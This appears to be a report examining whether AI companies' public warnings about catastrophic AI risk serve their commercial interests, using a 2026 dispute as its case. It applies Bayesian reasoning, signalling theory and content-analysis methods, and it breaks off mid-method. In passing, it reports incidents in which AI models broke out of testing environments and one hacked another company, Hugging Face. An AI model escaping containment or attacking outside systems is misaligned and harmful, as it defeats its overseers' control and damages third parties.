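# Testing whether AI companies' warnings about AI risk serve their commercial interests

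## What the accusation says and who makes it

Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies have warned publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some have said that it could cause human extinction. In this report, "risk rhetoric" means such statements by an AI company or its staff. Many critics claim that AI companies issue risk rhetoric, or keep it up, because it serves their commercial interests. This claim is the hype hypothesis, and critics direct it mostly at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

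Law professors, a former OpenAI team leader and an adviser to the US president have made this accusation. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and some of their complaints contradict each other.

### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Several Anthropic colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *Why did this AI doomer moment break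 the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the size of Coxon's audience with earlier cases, including a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI that drew 6.1 million views in 2024. Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than Leike, because false warnings can spread in the same way as true ones.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up with the models. He also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, a prediction Berkowitz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Demis Hassabis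 of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

David Sacks gave the first response from Washington on September 13. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House "AI czar" until March. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). By September 16 he was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump called the talk of danger to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

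Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. In an Associated Press story of September 27, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. She tentatively suggested political influence ahead of the midterm elections and money from the coming share sales. Experts and former government evaluators told her that the companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The story establishes a possible motive but is otherwise weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares in a nervous market also has good reason to tell buyers that its product is safe.

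The dispute continued through November. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. On November 30 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis again called for limits on AI, and Sacks again replied that Amodei's plan would favour the largest companies.

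### From "criti-hype" to the extinction statement

The suspicion that fear sells technology predates the dispute over AI companies' warnings. In a 2021 post, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' inflated claims about its power. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts how the writer Cory Doctorow took up the term. Doctorow has mocked the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg offers to investors, meaning the claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns the public about this power endorses Meta's claim to have it.

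Vinsel was complaining about critics, the professors and journalists who turned companies' boasts about their technology into frightening predictions. With AI, the companies began making frightening predictions too, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's word, "criti-hype," to talk of AI doom. But calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the claims about the technology's power are inflated, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are.

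The accusation took its present form on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected several of the immediate replies. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want to start, but in a short summary for the magazine he wrote that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs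 the Center for AI Safety, explained the signatures differently. He said many people in the field already had these worries privately, and the statement let them say so publicly.

A similar argument had followed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute two months earlier. The letter asked labs to pause training their largest models for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who worked on AI's existing harms objected that the letter dwelt on speculative ones.

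### Three ways in which fear might pay

The simplest version of the hypothesis is that companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise its power. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, restated it a month after Coxon resigned, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argued that because AI costs enormous sums to build, the companies need investors to believe that they are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and need the public to use it for nearly everything. In his view, people will readily trust a machine with their office email if they think it could wipe out civilization. The law professor Ryan Calo had described a related mechanism in Undark in 2023, in which businesses and schools that hear how formidable AI is fear being left behind without it, and politicians fear being left behind by China.

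Serazio's own research doesn't fit this version well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which advertisers have long used to sell office products. If talk of danger helps sell AI, it probably does so through the news that investors and corporate buyers follow rather than through commercials.

Sacks is the best-known proponent of the regulatory version, in which companies issue warnings to bring about rules that favour established firms. His target at first was an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks answered in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the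 public. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his answer the same day, and *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes the exchange.

Safety rules can help large AI companies commercially because the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. If a law required a $10 million safety audit for each new model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on one audit, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. Sacks argued in November 2026 that under Amodei's latest proposals, a big lab with one family of models could absorb such costs, but the makers of many small custom models could not. He has also named two other benefits to the labs. One is an exemption from antitrust law, which he says they want "so you can form a cartel," since rivals that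 lawfully agree to slow down are no longer competing on speed. The other is an official approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that lets injured customers sue.

In the distraction version, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the September warnings had pushed aside present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. Calo argues in his Undark essay that reducing bias, surveillance, job losses or energy use takes staff and money, and that shareholders dislike the expense. He predicted that acting against extinction would cost the companies little more than some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. His argument also depends on a premise he states openly, that money and attention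 are finite, so concern for one danger takes them away from the other. That may be true, but it is a factual claim about audiences and budgets, and Calo offers no measurements to support it.

Bristow and colleagues list all of these mechanisms as ways that talk of existential risk has corporate value. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) They add that such talk helps companies recruit staff by making the work sound important, and helps the media because alarming stories attract readers. On their account, an academic with no stake in any company can promote companies' interests by accident. The list is a useful catalogue but thin evidence, because much of the cited support is commentary, including a *Nature* editorial and a blog post. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that people disagree about whether companies benefit.

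### Opposite complaints from left and right

Critics on the left and officials on the right both speak of regulatory capture, but they fear opposite results. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Calo also suspected the companies of wanting easier rules, and noted that Altman had threatened to leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. These critics fear that companies will write weak laws for themselves. Sacks thinks the companies want strict laws that would crush their smaller rivals, and his remedy is fewer laws.

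A company could in principle pursue both regulatory capture and distraction, by supporting heavy requirements for frontier models while resisting rules on copyright or surveillance. But the two accusations are hard to test together unless critics specify which rule they mean. If every strict law counts as capture and every lenient one as distraction, no law could count as evidence in the companies' favor.

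The critics' own interests deserve the same scrutiny. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he says the cost of the rules he opposes would fall on startups, which venture capitalists fund. His interest doesn't refute his argument about fixed costs, just as Amodei's shareholding doesn't refute a warning about extinction.

### What the companies answer

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's September essay acknowledges that doing so gets Anthropic "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture." He had replied at length to the charge of hurting startups a year earlier, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic supported,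 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a real answer to Sacks on SB 53, but not on proposals that might lack one.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to a recent pause in the training of its most advanced models. The pause is more persuasive than a speech because halting a training run costs money. But it followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI had reason to stop regardless of what its leaders believed about extinction.

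The main opposing view is that the warnings are bad for business. Gavin Baker, an investor, argued in August 2026 that Amodei was feeding public hostility to AI and making life difficult for the whole industry. He said this on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), so listeners could hear Anthropic accused both of profiting from fear and of ruining its own market with it. *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, a right-leaning opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, gives an example of the warnings hurting the company: Anthropic lobbied for export controls on advanced chips, and the government then imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

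Amodei rejected Baker's criticism, though he might have welcomed it, since a warning that drives customers away is hard to explain as a sales pitch. He wrote that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they have yet to deliver the benefits they promised, rather than because of executives' warnings. If he is right, the warnings have hurt his company less than its defenders tend to suppose.

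Kahn himself disputes that regulation leads to monopoly. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely, and the big chains probably find compliance easier, but the city still has more than 3,000 places to eat. A rule can favour large firms somewhat and still leave the public better off.

### Sincerity, effect and truth

People in this debate often treat three questions as one: whether those who issue the warnings believe them, whether the warnings make money for the companies, and whether the danger is real.

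Suppose the owner of a small firm prints a warning on her drain cleaner that the fumes can kill. She believes it. Shoppers take the warning as proof that the cleaner is strong, and sales double. Then a toxicologist tests the fumes and finds them harmless. Her warning was sincere, profitable and false. If the warning had put shoppers off, it would have been sincere, costly and false. If she had invented the danger to increase sales, but the fumes had turned out to be deadly, it would have been insincere, profitable and true. A warning can be sincere or insincere, profitable or costly, and true or false, in any of the eight combinations.

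Critics of AI companies hold several of these positions. Calo thought that most signers of the 2023 statement were genuinely worried, that the worry helped their industry, and that the risk was low. Serazio allows that the danger may be real and says that the warnings work as a pitch, "intentional or not," which leaves open whether they are sincere. Sacks doubts both the motives and the danger. He said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But in August he had written that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize," which seems at odds with the view that its makers exaggerate its power.

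People who defend the companies can confuse the questions just as easily. VandeHei and Allen observe that businesses have nearly always fought limits on competition, that AI companies are now begging for them, and that "maybe we should believe them." Such an unusual request is some reason to think that the executives are afraid. Whether they are right to be afraid depends on what AI systems can do, and the evidence on that has changed since the argument began. Calo wrote in 2023 that he saw no obvious path from the models of the day to an AI that could escape every effort to contain it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents weaken Calo's case that the danger is remote, but they have no bearing on what Altman believed when he signed the statement or on whether signing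 it was good for OpenAI.

Proof that the warnings are sincere would not rule out the hype hypothesis either, which also covers warnings that a company keeps making because they are profitable. A firm can employ researchers who are sincerely frightened and put them in front of journalists because investors like what they hear. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added: "This is not a marketing stunt." He was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, but a researcher may know no more than anyone else about why employers let their staff say such things in public.

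## Turning the accusation into predictions that can fail

Surgeons earn more when they recommend an operation, and some recommend operations that their patients don't need. A patient can't identify the dishonest surgeons by the fee, because honest surgeons collect it too. She would learn more from what a surgeon recommends when an operation would earn the surgeon nothing.

Profit from AI warnings is ambiguous in the same way. But the hype hypothesis implies that companies would drop or soften their warnings if they stopped being profitable, and evidence can count for or against that prediction. Some critics phrase the accusation so that it doesn't make this prediction. Serazio, for instance, calls the warnings a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them as one, so nothing an executive did could count against the claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar view to Meredith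 Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff. On this view, talk of a superintelligent takeover "serves a crucial ideological function" by drawing attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power. This effect would explain why companies talk this way only if they noticed it and adjusted their statements, or if investors funded the companies that warned and withheld money from those that didn't.

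### Predictions for each version

The advertising version of the accusation holds only if some audience pays more after hearing about the danger. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, names investors as that audience. If so, warnings should cluster before funding rounds and share sales, and even a warning with no technical news should raise the price investors will pay. The second prediction could easily fail, since a severe warning would normally lower a company's valuation. But the TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec suggested in September 2026 that investors may value a model more highly the more dangerous it seems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among TechCrunch editors.

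The main test of the regulatory version of the accusation is which rules a company supports. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals should support duties with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms. It should also warn more loudly while legislators are drafting a bill.

The distraction version implies that warnings follow bad news about present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) claims that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding public debate with potential future risks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) claims that existential-risk talk "reinforces calls for unregulated progress." Sacks, however, accuses the companies of wanting regulation. If a lab campaigns for a strict and binding law on frontier models, that is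 evidence against the *Deep Hype* claim and may be evidence for Sacks's.

The table sets out what each version predicts, with sincere belief in the last row for comparison.

| Explanation | Timing of warnings | Main audience | Policies the company supports | Investor response | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising version | Before funding rounds, share sales and launches | Investors and corporate buyers | Few; it resists rules that delay sales | Investors pay more after a warning with no technical news | The company keeps warning where this loses it money or customers |
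| Regulatory version | While officials are drafting rules | Legislators and regulators | Licences, audits and other fixed costs, with no exemption for small firms | Large labs gain value relative to small rivals when such rules become likelier | The company backs rules that bind only itself and its largest rivals |
| Distraction version | After news of present harms, or when bills on them advance | The press, the public and legislators | Rules for future models; it resists rules on bias, copyright or energy use | Little, unless investors expect fewer lawsuits | The company backs costly rules on present harms too |
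| Sincere belief | When models show new dangerous abilities, and before the company had anything to sell | All audiences, in similar terms | Rules that bind the company, even at a cost | No prediction | The company drops the warnings when they become expensive, or its private documents contradict them |

Timing is the weakest of these tests because frontier labs launch products, raise money and make filings so often. Suppose a lab has six such events a year, evenly spaced, and a critic treats any warning within two weeks before or after one as suspicious. The suspicious periods cover 168 days, so 46 percent of warnings issued on random dates would fall inside them. Finding half of a lab's warnings in those periods is therefore almost no evidence that the lab timed them for commercial reasons.

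Investors' reactions can show whether a warning was profitable, but not whether profit was the motive. A company may profit from a warning it would have issued anyway, and an executive who hoped to profit may have misjudged the market. A company's support for particular policies is better evidence of motive, provided that the critic says beforehand which policies would count for the accusation and which would count against it.

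### Other reasons to warn

The rival explanation is that the people giving the warnings sincerely believe them. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI later that year, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." OpenAI had no product to advertise then. Altman may still have had a commercial motive, because he was about to seek backing for a new laboratory, and Musk, who became one of its main early donors, shared the worry.

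A second explanation is that people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely than others both to found an AI lab and to fear AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, recall in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and to Amodei before he joined it. They advised all three against their plans. If their account is right, these executives knew the case for danger before they had anything to sell, and it is unsurprising that the people best placed to profit from the warnings also believe them.

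Companies may also warn to protect themselves in court, since a customer or shareholder will find it harder to claim that a company hid a danger it had announced. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, joked that Anthropic's lawyers must be working out how to tell investors that the company's technology could destroy humanity, which would have a material adverse effect on its business. If legal protection is the motive, the warnings should be broad and lawyerly and appear in documents that few people read, with no special effort to attract attention.

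Finally, executives may be responding to their own staff. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that executives are pandering to worried researchers and lawmakers to look like the "good guys." If so, warnings would follow resignations and internal protests, as Amodei's September essay followed Coxon's departure by four days. Companies have a commercial interest in keeping their researchers, so this explanation overlaps with the hype hypothesis. But it implies that the warnings are meant for employees, and a company in this position would gain nothing by frightening investors.

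### How far an observation should move a reader

Because the explanations share so many predictions, the useful question about any observation is how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. Take two hypotheses that can't both be true. Under "hype," a company would drop its warnings if they stopped paying, and under "sincerity" it would keep them. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the effect of an observation:

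odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation under hype ÷ its probability under sincerity)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus one.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a company's warning is hype, and then learns that the company issued it shortly before a funding round. Labs raise money so often that this timing is likely either way, with a probability of, say, 0.6 if the warning is hype and 0.5 if it is sincere. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so the new odds are 1.2 to 1 and the probability of hype rises from 50 percent to 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55 percent. The timing fits the accusation but is only weak evidence for it.

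Now suppose the company keeps warning after it has clearly lost a large contract because of its warnings. This might have a probability of 0.1 if the warnings are hype and 0.4 if they are sincere. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers the probability of hype from 50 percent to 20 percent. On these numbers, a sincere company would have a 60 percent chance of giving in and no longer warning, compared with 90 percent for a company that warned for profit.

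A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that go into it. If hype and staff pressure would each produce a warning before a funding round with a probability of 0.6, observing such a warning gives no reason to prefer hype to staff pressure.

The ratios of several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given either hypothesis. Ten such observations with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 6.2, which takes even odds to 86 percent. The statements that followed Coxon's resignation were not independent, because each made the next more likely whatever the speakers' motives. Treating them as separate pieces of evidence for hype, or for sincerity, would count much of the same evidence more than once.

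In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out how much evidence a second expert's agreement adds. When two experts agree, the likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a second factor. This factor is the probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees in both cases, so the factor is 1 and his opinion adds nothing. The factor is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru 80 percent of the time regardless of the truth.

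Goldman's result limits how much evidence either side can claim from the number of people who agree with it. A hundred columnists who repeat one another's suspicion of AI companies provide little more evidence than the first, and so do a hundred researchers who took their estimate of the danger from the same few colleagues. A researcher who has tested a colleague's reasons and would have rejected bad ones does add evidence.

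### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most risk rhetoric is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, explains that a rational listener learns nothing from cheap talk if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, but can learn something if their interests partly align. The advertising version of the accusation describes the first kind of speaker, one who wants investors to pay more whether or not the product is dangerous. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk generally works well and the view that it is never credible. An entry in the New Palgrave economics dictionary, also called *Cheap Talk* (2018), notes that the more biased an expert is, the noisier the information they can credibly give a decision maker, and that the decision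 maker can do better by consulting additional experts.

A signal is more convincing when sending it requires a sacrifice, but the sacrifice has to be greater for a speaker who is bluffing. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their use of AI, takes this condition from Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling. If honest and dishonest speakers have to make the same sacrifice, both can send the message and the audience can't tell them apart.

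A hypothetical lab could earn $300 million by releasing a model three months early. If its managers believe an early release carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion, they expect to lose $500 million and hold the model back. If they put the chance at 0.1 percent, they expect to lose only $10 million, so waiting would leave the company $290 million worse off. Whether they delay therefore shows which estimate they believe, unless the publicity from announcing a model "too dangerous to release" is worth more than $290 million, in which case they would wait under either estimate.

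CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals into four types in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and applied them to AI. A company can tie its hands by making a public promise, such as to test its models, that it would be embarrassed to break. It can sink costs at the start by building testing facilities, or take on instalment costs such as ongoing verification of its systems. It can also pay reducible costs, which it may recover later, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret. Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sincerity, because a company that expects to recover the money through better products would spend it whether or not it was sincere.

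Individuals can send costly signals too. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about danger because Coxon gave up his job over his judgment. His resignation is good evidence of what he believed, but it doesn't show much about why Anthropic's executives issue warnings, since they gave up nothing when he left.

For a company, the most interesting recent candidate is Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page document on this model, the most capable it had developed, and declined to release it generally because of its skill at hacking. Selected partners received access so they could repair their software first. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing," which Ding (2026) treats in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* as a natural reading for a competitor.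 Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because they don't know how much revenue Anthropic gave up or how much the publicity was worth. Anthropic also published summaries of the model's benchmark results, so buyers didn't have to infer its power from the warning.

Ding's paper models mathematically a lab that discovers verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders fix the weakness, but it also suggests to a rival lab that the first may be ahead, which may lead the rival to speed up. In Ding's numerical example, the rival starts with a 22 percent probability that the first lab has reached an advanced stage. A warning raises this to 60 percent, so it does advertise the lab's progress. If every lab with such evidence had to publish it, a warning would raise the probability to 70 percent. Voluntary warnings raise it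 less because advanced labs have more to lose from being chased and so keep quiet more often. Among labs with such evidence, 18 percent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others.

Warnings can also backfire on the lab in this example, since the rival speeds up after 61 percent of them. Ding proves that if a lab's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of a shared accident, its choice to publish despite this reaction shows that its warnings make an accident less likely overall. That guarantee no longer holds if the lab also gains publicity, subsidies or legal protection. When Ding raises the total reward from 4 units to 7, warnings go from reducing the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points to increasing it by 0.077, so a profitable warning can do harm even if it is true.

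A further test follows from the model, which is whether a lab announces a weakness publicly when it could protect almost as many people by reporting it to defenders confidentially. A preference for public announcements in such cases would support the advertising version. But Ding's results apply to warnings that come with verifiable evidence. A statement that AI might cause human extinction comes with no such evidence and is much closer to cheap talk.

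### When one cause produces everything

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, June 2026) pointed out that within a fortnight both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models and filed confidential paperwork to sell shares. A jump in AI capability could cause all three, even though the timing looks damning. Better models give researchers new reasons to worry, give the company something to launch and attract investors. The jump would then be a confounder, a third factor that makes warnings and money rise together even if neither affects the other.

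The effect can be large. Suppose 25 out of 100 months contain a jump in capability. In those months a lab has an 80 percent chance of issuing a warning and, independently, an 80 percent chance of raising money. In the other 75 months both chances are 20 percent.

| | Months with a warning | ...and new money | Months without a warning | ...and new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump (25 months) | 20 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
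| No jump (75 months) | 15 | 3 | 60 | 12 |
| All months | 35 | 19 | 65 | 16 |

In this example, companies receive money in 54 percent of months with a warning and 25 percent of months without one, even though the warnings have no effect on investors. The difference disappears among jump months alone, when companies receive money 80 percent of the time with or without a warning. Real data are harder to sort because there is no agreed measure of when a jump has occurred. The most useful cases are therefore warnings without a new model and new models without a warning.

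Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, ask whether existential-risk talk causes investment at all. They reconstruct the distraction version of the accusation as an argument with two premises. The first is that the talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk caused it, and, if so, whether it would distract anyone.

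They accept that investment rose alongside talk of extinction, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the talk caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. The timing supports this explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement. They also question whether more investment distracts from present harms, because some of the new money could go towards fixing them.

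Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements with staff discouraged them from reporting safety risks to regulators. If the company profited from fear, it might be expected to let employees talk, though it might also want to choose which fears reached the public. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The distraction version predicts the opposite, but this is only one governor's record.

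Their analysis shows that critics hadn't ruled out the confounder, but the warnings may still have affected investment. The paper contains no measurement that could separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which could have started a boom that the warnings then enlarged. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this defence of existential-risk talk also has an interested party among its authors.

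### Whether motive matters to the truth

Proving that every AI company's warning was a sales pitch would not change how dangerous the models are. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in the already mentioned supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the way to find out whether AI is dangerous is to study the technology. Logic textbooks usually support them. The textbooks class answering a claim by alleging that the speaker has a selfish motive, known as a circumstantial ad hominem, as a fallacy of relevance. David Hitchcock disputes this in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*.

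The argument refutes the reasoning that there is nothing to fear because the companies profit from fear. It is less effective when the executives' word is the evidence. Few people can judge for themselves whether a future AI system would escape human control, so many rely on what insiders tell them, as VandeHei and Allen did when they suggested believing the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that profit is slightly relevant to how far to trust the chief executives. They also rely on testimony when they mention a Nobel laureate and hundreds of researchers who share their alarm.

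Bayes' rule shows how much motive matters. Suppose an executive who speaks only from belief would issue a warning with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a listener's probability of danger from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose an executive who warns because it pays would do so with a probability of 0.9 in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener should stay at 50 percent. A listener who can't tell which executive is speaking, and thinks both equally likely, should average the probabilities. The averages are 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it isn't, which put the probability of danger at about 61 percent, so doubt about motive weakens the warning but doesn't make it evidence of safety.

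Goldman points out that interests can distort even an honest expert's opinion. He cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The researchers funded by drug companies may still have believed what they wrote.

In the drug studies, everyone knows which conclusion the sponsor would prefer, but people disagree about whether alarm over AI helps or hurts AI companies. If alarm brings in money, their executives have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and listeners should discount their warnings. If it drives away customers and invites regulation, the executives have a reason to play the danger down, and their warnings deserve more weight than a neutral observer's.

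Some evidence depends very little on anyone's word. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they left traces on another company's computers, and O'Kane thought the episode looked more like a loss of control than a packaged advertisement. By contrast, Ha described Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction as a subjective probability with no calculation that anyone could check. A reader who adopts the figure is therefore trusting Hubinger, and has good reason to ask what might have influenced him.

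## Measuring what executives say

Testing whether AI executives warn more often before a share sale, or describe the danger differently to senators than to investors, requires counting their warnings. A collection of alarming quotations isn't enough, because it leaves out everything else the executives said. Researchers instead use content analysis, sorting texts into defined categories by written rules so that they can count and compare them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) quotes a standard definition, in which the goal is to make "replicable and valid inferences" from texts. An inference is replicable if other researchers who follow the same rules also reach it, and valid if the categories capture what the researcher wanted to measure.

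### From texts to numbers

The choice of texts can decide the result. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The sample covers only companies that were listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers left out most interviews and speeches. Leaders of AI companies are famous for talking about misalignment, so a study of podcasts might well find the reverse. The safest course is to fix the speakers, dates and types of text before reading anything, and then to use every text that qualifies or a random sample of them.

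Next comes the codebook, the written rules for assigning texts to categories. A codebook for risk rhetoric has to separate the dangers that the hype hypothesis treats differently. The distraction version, for example, is a claim about how much executives say about extinction compared with present harms. A simple codebook might look like this:

| Category | What belongs in it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
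| Extinction | Human extinction, or permanent loss of control over AI | "Very dangerous," with no outcome named |
| Misuse | People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud | AI acting against its operators' wishes |
| Job loss | AI replacing workers or lowering their pay | Forecasts of higher productivity that don't mention workers |
| Present harms | Harm that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination | The same harm predicted for future systems |
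| Unspecified | Severe harm of no stated kind | Anything that fits another category |

A statement can have two labels. For example, fraud that criminals are already committing with AI is both misuse and a present harm. Vague statements are harder to label. In a 2023 interview quoted by Bareis (2026) in *Ask Me Anything*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the *New York Times* that AI "clearly has the potential to cause harm in a deep way." Under the rule, his remark is "unspecified" because he named no outcome, though a coder who has just read ten extinction warnings may mistake it for another.

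A researcher could avoid such disputes by searching for the word "extinction," since everyone would get the same count. But the search would include an executive who said that AI will not cause extinction and miss one who said that it could kill everybody. Nakamura and colleagues call this the usual trade-off, in which mechanical rules are easy to replicate but less valid.

With the codebook written, at least two people apply it separately to the same statements. The share of statements on which they agree is a flattering measure, because two coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

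kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

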